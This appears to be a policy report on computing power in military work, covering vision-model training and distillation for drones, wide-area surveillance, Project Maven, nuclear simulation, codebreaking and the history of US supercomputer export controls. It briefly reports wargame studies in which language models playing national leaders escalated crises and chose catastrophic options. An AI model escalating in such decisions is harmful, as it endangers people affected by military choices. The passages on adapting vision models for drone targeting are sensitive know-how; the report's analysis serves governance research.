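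Self-supervised learning then removed the need for human labels, so developers could use far larger image collections. A model can learn, for example, by matching different views of the same image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced the original DINO method, reported training on 16 GPUs for three days, or 1,152 GPU-hours. Four years later, DINOv3 took 53 times as many GPU-hours, on faster chips. Most of its data was a set of 1.7 billion images that Siméoni and colleagues selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures.

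The table compares several vision projects with the training run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. All the FLOP figures except the brain-imaging study's are estimates based on the published details.

| Model or study | Chips | Data | Chip-hours | Training FLOP | GPT-6 Astra's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2017 | 256 P100s | 1.28 million photographs, 90 passes | 256 | 3 × 10^18 | 300 million |
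| DINOv3, 2025 | 256 H100s | 1.7 billion images and smaller sets | 61,440 | 0.9–1.8 × 10^23 | 5,000–10,000 |
| DINOv3 satellite version, 2025 | H100s assumed | 493 million satellite images | About 7,000 (estimate) | 1–2 × 10^22 | 45,000–90,000 |
| UniverSat, 2026 | H100s | Public satellite datasets | 240 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 million |
| TESSERA v2, largest model, 2026 | 512 GB200-class GPUs | 14 billion pixel histories | About 1,400 (estimate) | 5 × 10^21 | 180,000 |
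| Brain-imaging study, all pretraining, 2026 | 64–256 GH200s at a time | Microscopic brain images | 315,973 | 9.4 × 10^22 | 10,000 |

Two methods give different estimates of DINOv3's total training compute. The first counts operations. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each patch, and the run processed 3.7 million patches at each of a million steps. That gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10^23 including the second copy of the model, which is used as a teacher. The second method uses chip time, and 61,440 H100-hours at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak give 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 1.8 × 10^23 in those chip-hours would require about 80% of that peak, which is implausible unless much of the arithmetic ran at 8 bits.

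The satellite version of DINOv3 used the same settings for about 118,000 steps, so its estimate is roughly 12% of the main model's. For TESSERA v2, Ball and colleagues' formula works out to about 18 FLOP per parameter for each observation, because every step sends the data through the model three times. Each pass handles 12 observations on average. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 512 GB200-class GPUs would finish the run in about three hours, though short sequences and slow data loading could make it take longer.

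Chip-hours alone can be misleading. *UniverSat* (2026), which presents another satellite model, reports 240 H100-hours but no FLOP total, so its estimate depends entirely on the 40% assumption. The same assumption would give the brain-imaging study 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost five times the total that *Samples, Sources, Space* reports, because the study's chips averaged only about 8% of their 16-bit peak.

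Much of this work ran on public supercomputers, including the brain study on JUPITER. Ball and colleagues used 1,024 chips of Britain's Isambard-AI for 395 small training runs before they built their large model. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes a family of atmospheric satellite models, with 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters, that researchers trained on Frontier.

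Most of the compute in the DINOv3 and UniverSat projects went to work other than the final training run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. DINOv3 estimates that the whole project took roughly 9 million GPU-hours, or 146 times as many as its main training run. The whole UniverSat project took about 30,000 GPU-hours, or 125 times as many as its final run. A rule that counts only the final run would leave out more than 99% of the GPU-hours in both cases.

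Compute is also an uncertain measure of what a vision model can do. In the 395 TESSERA runs, the model's error on its training task barely predicted its results on practical tasks, such as identifying crops. Ball and colleagues calculated that choosing models by training error would require roughly two to five times as much compute for the same practical performance. Their findings apply to one family of satellite models, but they are a reason not to assume that scaling laws for language carry over to images.

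### Wide-area imagery

Inference can also need a large cluster when images arrive continuously. ARGUS-IS, an airborne camera system that the US military's research agency DARPA commissioned, was designed to watch tens of square kilometres at once. Its sensor has 1.8 billion pixels. Suppose that a vision transformer with 300 million parameters examines every frame:

- At 12 frames per second, the camera produces 21.6 billion pixels per second.
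- A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 256, so the model receives about 84 million patches per second.
- Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each patch, so the total is 84 million × 300 million × 2, or about 50 petaFLOP/s.

The system's resolution is well documented. *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, an article by its developers, describes 368 imaging chips of five megapixels each, or 1.84 gigapixels in total. The frame rate is less certain. New Atlas reports 12 frames per second, while sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2010) reports 15, which would raise the computing requirement to 63 petaFLOP/s. The U.S. Army's *Warfighters to get improved 'eyes in the sky'* gives a figure of 10, but this is the rate of the video sent to the ground, which may differ from the sensor's own rate.

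The calculation also assumes full resolution and no overlap between tiles, and it leaves out attention, which would add about 3% with 224-pixel tiles and about two-thirds with 1,024-pixel tiles. About 128 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak could supply 50 petaFLOP/s. They would draw around 90 kilowatts before cooling, which is far too much for a drone.

Sending all the video to a data centre would not work either. At 12 bits per pixel, the raw video comes to about 259 gigabits per second, while the radio link has a capacity of 0.274 gigabits per second, according to the developers' article. ARGUS-IS therefore processes the video on board and sends down only what its users request. It can send at least 65 small video windows at 12 frames per second, which together contain about 1% of the sensor's pixels. Its on-board computer performs more than 10 trillion operations per second, roughly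 a five-thousandth of what the example needs.

An operator could reduce the load to about 11 H100s by analysing one frame per second, but a car at 50 km/h would move 14 metres between frames, making it harder to follow in traffic. If the operator also used a model with 21 million parameters, one H100 would be enough. Multiple chips could work on separate tiles without all-reduce, but they would need to receive the images quickly.

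### Project Maven

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multi-Aperture Sparse Imager Video System* notes that the volume and complexity of wide-area video can keep analysts from producing timely assessments. The US Department of Defense faced the same problem with ordinary drone video, and in 2017 it started Project Maven to find objects in the footage with computer vision.

In an image-analysis pipeline of this kind, drones and satellites send pictures to a data centre or a server in the field. A vision model marks possible vehicles, buildings or people and gives each detection a confidence score. Other software places the detections on a map alongside reports from other sources. Analysts check the results and decide what to pass on, and developers can use the analysts' corrections to train the next version of the model.

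The main product today is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract would extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

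Maven is now used for much more than image analysis. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported that Poland had signed a contract for the software in November 2026 to support military decision-making.

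The number of users is a poor measure of how much computing power Maven uses for computer vision. A model can analyse an image once for thousands of people to view, while footage from one wide-area camera with a handful of users could occupy a cluster. To estimate that computing power, outsiders would need to know how much imagery the system processes, how often, and with what size of model.

### Shrinking a model to fit a drone

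A drone may need to recognise objects without help from a data centre, because radio links are slow and an enemy can jam them. Developers can train a large model centrally and then transfer much of its ability to a small one through distillation, which trains the small model (the student) to produce outputs similar to those of the large model (the teacher) on the same images. They can then store the student's weights at 8 bits or fewer and adapt the software to the drone's chip.

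Siméoni and colleagues distilled DINOv3 into vision transformers of between 21 million and 800 million parameters, and into four models of another design for devices with limited computing power. The 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as the original, which is eight times larger.

Ball and colleagues at Cambridge and Nvidia tested even smaller models. On a set of 15 mapping tasks, their 2-billion-parameter teacher scored 0.608, a student with 44 million parameters scored 0.593, and one with 1 million scored 0.560. The smallest student matched AlphaEarth, a Google model with 480 million parameters. The team had used these tasks while developing its models, so the comparison may favour its models, but the 44-million-parameter student also beat AlphaEarth on 14 datasets that the team had set aside.

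The savings are large enough to change what hardware a drone needs. A high-definition camera at 30 frames per second produces about 243,000 patches per second. The full DINOv3 model would need 3.3 petaFLOP/s to process them, which is about what eight H100s deliver at 40% of peak. The 21-million-parameter student would need about 10 trillion FLOP/s, which is within the range of edge modules that draw tens of watts. Its weights would take up 21 MB at 8 bits each.

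The developer of a drone still has to teach the model which objects to look for, but this fine-tuning can take little computing power. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) adapted an open vision model, DINOv2, to recognise British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. A full training run took 44 minutes on one GPU and used 3.8 GB of its memory. A developer with labelled pictures of military vehicles could follow the same procedure.

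### Which stages compute controls can reach

Large-scale training is the easiest stage to control, but vision models need much less computing power to train than frontier language models. The GPUs in the DINOv3 run drew about 0.18 megawatts at full power, while Sastry and colleagues' example of a detectable cluster draws more than 25 megawatts. A regulator is unlikely to detect a run like DINOv3's from its power use, and a legal threshold set for frontier language models would not cover it.

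| Stage | Example | What a regulator could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 256 H100s for ten days | Cloud bills or a supercomputer's job records |
| Experiments beforehand | Most of DINOv3's 9 million GPU-hours | A customer's total use, if the rules cover more than the final run |
| Distillation | 64 H100s for TESSERA v2 | Cloud records, but the job resembles many others |
| Fine-tuning | One GPU for 44 minutes | Almost nothing |
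| Central inference | About 128 H100s for one wide-area camera | Chip purchases or a long rental, unless the site is secret |
| Inference on a drone | One small module | The sale of the chip |

The operator of a public supercomputer is best placed to monitor training because it approves each project in advance, whereas a cloud provider may not know what a customer is training.

The time needed to exchange data keeps most large training runs on closely connected machines, which helps regulators. Training across several sites is still possible, which is one reason some rules count linked data centres together. Developers can use fast links between sites, or let each site train alone for a few hundred steps before combining results. A 224-second exchange every 500 steps would add less than half a second per step on average, although the model may learn less well.

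Meta released the DINOv3 models, including the small ones, so anyone who downloads them can skip the large training run, the distillation, and any controls on either. An export rule could still restrict the chip in a drone, but a rule based on processing speed would have to cover hardware that also runs factory cameras and delivery robots. Frontier models that accept images as well as text are easier to regulate, because any compute controls on their language training also apply to them.

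## What armed forces and weapons laboratories use large computers for

Project Maven and drones account for only part of the military demand for compute. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists military uses in nuclear weapons programmes, cryptology (making and breaking codes), conventional weapons and military operations. Some of these uses take the full capacity of the largest supercomputers, while others need only a few chips.

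### Simulating nuclear weapons

The United States stopped its underground nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, modelling and simulation have been central to keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). The laboratories must judge, without test explosions, whether a warhead will still work after its materials have aged or engineers have replaced a part.

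A weapons simulation, like a weather forecast, divides space into small cells and time into short steps. Scientists call it multiphysics because it models several physical processes together, such as the motion of materials and the flow of radiation. Such simulations normally use 64-bit numbers.

Finer detail requires much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the time intervals usually have to be halved too, so the total computation rises 16-fold. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory planned El Capitan to be more than 15 times as powerful as the largest machine then serving US nuclear weapons work, according to its annual report (LLNL (2024)). For a simulation of this type, the whole increase would be enough to halve the cell width about once.

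Scientists can also use compute for an ensemble, which is a set of runs with different inputs. If ten properties of a weapon are uncertain and each could be high or low, covering every combination would take 2^10 = 1,024 runs, although statistical sampling can reduce the number. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the weapon's performance is.

One detailed run takes as much computing as 16 runs at half the resolution, so a laboratory has to choose between detail and coverage. In a newsletter, LLNL reported that its designers had used El Capitan for three-dimensional ensembles at medium resolution and for several highly detailed single runs. Both contributed to the annual assessment of the stockpile.

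### The 1998 study of who would gain

Scientists check a simulation code by simulating a past test and comparing the result with what their instruments recorded. How far they can trust the code for a new design depends on the quality of those measurements and on how closely the design resembles something they have tested.

This was the main point of a study that the US Department of Energy finished in June 1998. It examined how other countries could use imported high-performance computers in their nuclear programmes. The department concluded that the benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country had relevant test data of high quality. GAO summarised its findings for different countries, some of them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second:

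| Country | Expected benefit from high-performance computers |
|---|---|
| China | The greatest potential benefit, particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests |
| India and Pakistan | Possibly better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, thanks to data from their tests in May 1998 |
| Russia | Less benefit, because of its long testing experience, but more confidence in its stockpile |
| A new nuclear state | Little benefit, because personal computers were adequate for the simple designs it could probably build |

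Nuclear test data can make computers more useful to a weapons program, but a large amount of it can also reduce the need for them. India and Pakistan could do more with the same computers after their tests, while Russia had tested so much that it needed simulation less. China was probably in between. It had enough data to check a simulation code, but it had tested far fewer devices than Russia or the United States, so it could learn more from simulation than they could.

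The study estimated potential benefits but did not show that any country had obtained them. Its figures for computer speed are also mostly outdated. A rating of 4,000 MTOPS is roughly 4 billion 64-bit operations per second, and the peak speed of one H100 is about 17,000 times higher. Good test data are still scarce.

The American laboratories now collect new data without nuclear explosions. Experiments at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a very large laser, measure how materials and systems behave under extreme conditions. LLNL (2026) lists these experiments among the capabilities essential for certifying future weapons.

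### The American weapons laboratories' machines

El Capitan is now the second-fastest machine on the TOP500, behind China's LineShine. Livermore also has smaller systems, including Lynx, which entered service in June 2026 and will do some classified work. Lynx is mainly for conventional simulation, but the laboratory is looking for ways to add AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

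The next two large machines, Mission and Vision, will go to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both machines on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which NNSA wants to run AI agents as well as simulations (NNSA, 2026). The agency's head said the machines would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes", but this is an aim, as neither machine is running yet.

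Buying such machines has become harder. *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With 'Business as Usual'* (Blatt, 2023) summarised a National Academies warning that NNSA could no longer rely on the computing industry's growth to meet its needs. Chipmakers now design many of their fastest products for low-precision AI work, so a laboratory cannot assume that each new generation will speed up its 64-bit codes equally.

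### Missiles and hypersonic vehicles

Missile designers use computers to calculate how air flows around a vehicle, how hot its surface becomes and what forces act on it. At hypersonic speeds, above five times the speed of sound, the air can become hot enough for its molecules to break apart, and the code then has to model chemistry as well as airflow. Designers repeat the calculation for different shapes, speeds and angles, usually using 64-bit numbers.

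Sandia National Laboratories leads the development of SPARC and EMPIRE, which the Exascale Computing Project supported. SPARC simulates the aerodynamics of a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere, and EMPIRE simulates electrically charged gas. The computing required rises with the level of detail as it does in a nuclear simulation, and a single vehicle shape may need runs at dozens of speeds and angles.

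Aircraft makers use closely related methods. In 2023, ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a partly redacted 2012 assessment of high-performance computing. It describes how Boeing combined wind-tunnel experiments with simulation to design the 787 airliner, which shortened the design cycle and gave engineers better data early on. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the US Department of Defense was also using high-performance computing to reduce the number and cost of its prototypes.

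The savings are easier to establish than any effect on the balance of military power. In 1998, American officials could not tell GAO how particular countries would use high-performance computers to develop missiles or conventional, chemical or biological weapons.

### Code-breaking

The simplest way to break a code is to try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work. A machine that could test 10^18 keys per second would try every 56-bit key, the length used in an American standard from the 1970s, in less than a tenth of a second. Trying every 128-bit key would take it about 11 trillion years, and a machine ten times as fast would need about a trillion.

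Agencies that read other countries' messages therefore look for shortcuts, such as a mathematical weakness in the encryption method, a mistake in the software or a stolen key. Large computers help them test for weaknesses and sort intercepted messages. Much of this work uses whole numbers and operations on single bits, so FLOP/s and floating-point precision are poor measures of it.

The scale of this work is largely secret. ODNI expected high-performance computing to become critical for cyber defence, because attackers were getting better at hiding their activity.

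### Signals analysis

Military receivers collect radio and radar signals that often overlap. To separate them, a computer calculates how much energy arrived at each frequency. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about 5N log₂N operations for a block of N samples. With blocks of about a million samples, that is 100 operations per sample. A receiver that takes a billion samples per second would need about 100 billion FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one modern GPU can do.

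If processing the signal from one receiver takes 100 billion FLOP/s, an array of 1,000 receivers would need 100 trillion FLOP/s. Comparing the signals from every pair, for example to locate a transmitter, adds more work because 1,000 receivers form 499,500 pairs. Calculations at 32 bits or fewer are often enough because the receivers record each sample with limited precision.

Speed of response can matter more than total capacity. A radar warning has to arrive before the missile does, so the computer often has to be on the ship or aircraft. Government and industry specialists told GAO in 2000 that clusters of ordinary computers might be impractical for battlefield tasks that needed very fast answers.

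AI can add a stage that identifies the type of radar or chooses a way to jam it. A small model may be enough, as with image recognition on a drone.

### Logistics and planning

Planners have to decide which supplies to send, by which route and in what order. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. A truck can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A machine checking 10^18 orders per second would check them all in under three seconds, but with 25 stops it would need about six months.

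Real planning software avoids this by ruling out most routes without checking them. A better algorithm can therefore help more than a much larger computer. A larger computer helps more when planners simulate a campaign thousands of times with different weather, losses or enemy decisions, because the runs can be split among many machines. Route planning mostly uses whole numbers, while the software that allocates supplies often calculates at 64-bit precision.

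The Pentagon wants AI to speed up such decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect information and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. AI would sort and analyse information for commanders, and part of the strategy would connect the system to nuclear command and control. In 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide spending on the programme and measure its progress.

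### Language models on classified networks

A language model can search reports, translate intercepted messages or write software for people who work with secret information. The computer that runs it must then be on a network cleared for that information.

In June 2026 NNSA and Amazon Web Services set up a cloud for secret nuclear weapons data, the first authorised to handle such data across the whole weapons enterprise. It connects laboratories and factories and supports simulation, engineering and data analysis. NNSA will also use it for its first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI (NNSA, 2026). The announcement did not name any models or give the number of chips.

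A rough calculation shows how much compute a classified language model might need. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a model read and write a million tokens (pieces of words) in an eight-hour day, and that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token:

- At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 200 billion FLOP.
- The day's 10 billion tokens take 2 × 10^21 FLOP.
- Spread over eight hours, that is about 69 petaFLOP/s.

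About 175 H100s could supply this if they ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, or about 700 if they ran at 10%. The 10% figure may be more realistic because memory often limits inference. At this rate of compute use, the organisation would take about 1,800 years to use as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

An armed force can therefore run a frontier model on a modest cluster if a company trains the model and agrees to supply it. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have already formed partnerships with leading AI companies. Heavier use would require more computing power, since AI agents that work for hours can process far more text than a model answering a person's questions.

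### What the US government says China does

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), justified the rule with a list of uses that it attributed to China:

- designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles
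- analysing the effects of weapons on the battlefield
- making military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate
- improving autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and other electronic warfare
- monitoring citizens with AI

The bureau had already placed 28 Chinese organisations covered by the rule on a restricted list. It said that four, listed in 2015, were involved with supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It listed another five in 2019 over exascale computing and military ties, and seven in 2021 for supporting China's armed forces, military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction programmes.

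These conclusions come from a government explaining its own restrictions, and the rule did not include the intelligence behind them. The Energy Department's 1998 finding that China had the most to gain makes the nuclear claim plausible but does not confirm it. The department's study offers no similar support for the claims about planning or jamming.

LineShine is better evidence of what China can compute. TOP500 (2026) reported that it is the first machine on the list to exceed two exaflops at 64 bits using only CPUs, so it reached the top without the GPUs that dominate AI. It has custom processors and its own type of interconnect, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It also leads the HPCG test, with 22.00 petaflops to El Capitan's 17.41.

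China therefore has at least one machine, LineShine, that is fast enough for very detailed weapons simulations. But LineShine is at a national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, and a speed ranking cannot show whether weapons designers use it or how good their codes and test data are.

### Whether military capability rises with compute

More compute almost always lets an armed force calculate more. The military benefit depends on the task, as the effect of a tenfold increase shows:

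| Use | What ten times the compute provides | What else limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and missile simulation | Cells about 1.8 times narrower, or ten times as many runs | Test data and understanding of the physics |
| Trying every key to a code | About three more bits of key | Whether the code has a weakness |
| Signals analysis | Ten times as many receivers | Quality of the receivers and speed of response |
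| Checking every route for a truck with 20 stops | Less than one extra stop | Algorithms and accurate information on supplies |
| Running a language model | Ten times as much text | Access to a good model and trust in its answers |

American departments disagreed in the 1990s about how much large computers mattered to military work. In August 1998 the Commerce Department defended its decision to relax controls on computer exports by telling GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. It argued that countries could do much military work on basic machines that nobody could keep from them, and that faster computers alone would not improve a country's arms industry.

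The Defense Department classed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare and as important for developing and using weapons of mass destruction. It also said such computers helped the United States keep its technological lead.

When GAO asked Commerce for its research, the department cited only a 1995 Stanford University study, which gave it mixed support. As GAO reported separately, the Stanford researchers thought controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much. But they also found that many American national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above, levels at which they had not ruled out controls.

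The Commerce and Defense Departments could both be right, because large computers can be valuable without being a choke point. Commerce's view fits a new nuclear state that needs only personal computers, or a planner with a good algorithm, while the Defense Department's fits a state that wants to maintain advanced warheads without testing them.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) argued in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that export controls on high-performance computers can work only if three conditions hold. There must be important security problems that a country cannot solve well without such computers, some countries of concern must have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible.

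In 2000 GAO reprinted a list of American applications compiled to examine the need for fast machines. The list included 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 125 had run at 20,000 MTOPS or less and 47 between 20,000 and 28,000. In August 2000 the president proposed raising the export limit for countries such as China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS, but his report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 applications.

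Goodman and his co-authors warned against treating these speeds as minimum requirements. An application may have run on a fast computer because one was available, and another machine with the same rating might handle it badly. The speeds are also dated. One H100 has a 64-bit peak about 2,400 times as high as 28,000 MTOPS, but owning one does not give a country 172 military capabilities, because it would also need the software, the data and people who know how to use them.

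The American laboratories have meanwhile taken on much larger problems. El Capitan's HPL speed is about 65 million times the 28,000 MTOPS limit, and the laboratories are already preparing its successors. This suggests that they still find more compute useful, but it does not show how much each new machine improves the weapons.

Evidence on other countries was even weaker. Goodman and colleagues asked the US national security agencies which countries could use high-performance computing productively, and for what, but received few answers. GAO had recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department study the question, but the department had not done so two years later. In 2012 ODNI still found the effect of high-performance computing on national security difficult to estimate, because it depended on people as well as machines.

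Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, suggest that compute is more closely linked to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. If they are right, governments could limit the compute used for military systems without restricting civilian AI. They present the link as a hypothesis and do not test it, but they call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

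In some systems, more compute could raise the stakes of a mistake by letting a military AI watch a larger area, control more drones or consider more plans before an opponent reacts. The small models that run on drones are the main counterexample to a link between compute and stakes.

In one of the language-model experiments that Fujimoto and Benz cite, five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five showed some escalation. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger of catastrophic choices. The risk therefore appeared in models of quite different sizes and abilities, but the models also differed in their data and safety training, so the results cannot isolate the effect of compute.

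More capable military computers may either reduce risk or increase it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Better analysis might have prevented the error, but a faster system that passed the warning straight to a missile force could have left Petrov no time to question it.

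A useful test would compare versions of the same system that differed only in compute. Researchers would measure each version's errors and unauthorised attacks in military exercises, then see whether risk rose faster with compute than in similar civilian tasks. They would have to vary training compute and inference compute separately, because an armed force that receives a finished model can increase inference compute without doing any training.

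## How supercomputer exports were controlled from the 1980s to the 2000s

The United States restricted exports of whole computers long before governments restricted AI chips. Exporters needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell machines above a set speed to certain countries, and the department could refuse or attach conditions. The limit rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By then, buyers could link several permitted machines into a system that exceeded the limit.

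### The arrangement with Japan

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s, the US government controlled nearly all computer exports to those countries. Mass production of personal computers made this impractical, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on a first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT.

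Supercomputers were easier to control because they were large, cost tens of millions of dollars and sold in small numbers. By the early 1980s, Japanese companies could make them as well as American ones. In 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their export controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995, *Building on the Basics*). They started with a list of the ten or so fastest machines and added new models that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. Some buyers had to accept safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded what the computer did.

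The United States did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that licensing decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and each gained 30 days to review the other's licence applications. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not accept more than 1,500.

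### What MTOPS measured

CoCom had adopted the MTOPS measure in 1990. Its formal name was composite theoretical performance, and officials could calculate it from a computer's design without running any software. It covered whole-number operations as well as floating-point ones and adjusted for the number of bits in each:

processor rating = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits/96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Further rules combined the ratings of several processors in one machine.

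The MTOPS measure left out how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory and how well processors were connected. In December 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. They still considered the measure adequate for a single processor, but by 2000 government and industry experts agreed that it needed replacing.

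### The Stanford framework

The 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman and his co-authors, sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, offered a method for choosing the limit. The method rested on the three conditions from the previous section: important problems that need fast computers, countries able to work on those problems, and computers that governments can control.

The lower bound was the speed of the most powerful computer that governments could not control. To find it, Goodman and colleagues considered how many units of each model companies had sold, how large the machines were, how easy they were to upgrade, and how many dealers handled them. They assumed that a successful model would become uncontrollable within about two years of its launch. If a country of concern already had a faster computer from another source, that computer's speed became the lower bound instead.

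The upper bound came from military applications. The researchers asked the people who ran these applications for the smallest computer that would still give useful results. Time often determined the answer, since an agency that needed to break a code within 24 hours required a faster machine than one that could wait a month. A limit above an application's minimum would release the computers needed for it, so the lowest such minimum above the lower bound became the upper bound:

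fastest uncontrollable computer < export limit < lowest requirement of the remaining applications

The researchers put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of applications, mostly in weapons research and development, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, which included defence against anti-ship missiles and detailed weather forecasts for military operations, needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore have been enforceable and useful.

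A cautious government could set the limit near the bottom of this range and control every computer it was able to. A government that gave more weight to trade could set it near the top, because exporting the computers in between would not make any important application easier.

Goodman and colleagues did not expect this range to last. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also expected better software to reduce the computing power that existing applications needed, so controls would remain useful only if new applications needed still faster machines.

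By 1995, export controls could no longer keep foreign governments from getting the computing power needed for some important applications. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). A foreign government could by then get that much computing power from machines that the Stanford researchers considered uncontrollable, although it would still need the engineers and factories to build the aircraft.

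### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The criteria included weapons programmes, national export controls, relations with the United States and United Nations sanctions.

| Tier | Examples | Licence rule from January 1996 | Licence rule from August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence needed | No licence needed |
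| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 45,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Above 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially banned | Exports essentially banned |

The civilian limit for tier 3 was at the top of the Stanford range. The military limit was 2,000 MTOPS, well below the range, and the researchers thought nobody could enforce a limit that low. Officials could not explain how they had chosen the military limit, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998).

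For a computer between the two limits, the need for a licence depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The exporter had to determine this, sometimes without information that only the government had. This was particularly hard in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the armed forces.

The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, although the new rules may not account for the whole drop. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

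### Sales to weapons organisations

Three cases showed how the system could fail. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had no export licence. Press reports put the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military users (Johnston, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998).

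Silicon Graphics replied that Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, and that it had not known the buyer, a scientific institute, was the weapons laboratory under another name. But the institute's own website and a directory that the Commerce Department published in 1995 both identified the institute as a nuclear weapons design centre.

A second Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained IBM computers after the United States had refused to approve sales for nuclear work. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 computers, while GAO refers to 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States at first demanded the computers back, but after two years of talks Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre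 in the same city.

In the third case, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, China, in 1997. The computer went back to the United States that November.

Buyers could also upgrade a computer after delivery. Johnston reports allegations that Chinese organisations bought machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards that took them past 2,000. GAO asked US agencies about such upgrades, but the agencies provided no evidence that countries of concern had made any that broke the rules. How often buyers upgraded machines this way is uncertain.

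In November 1997 Congress tightened the system. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if any one of several agencies objected within ten days. The department also had to check every such computer after delivery.

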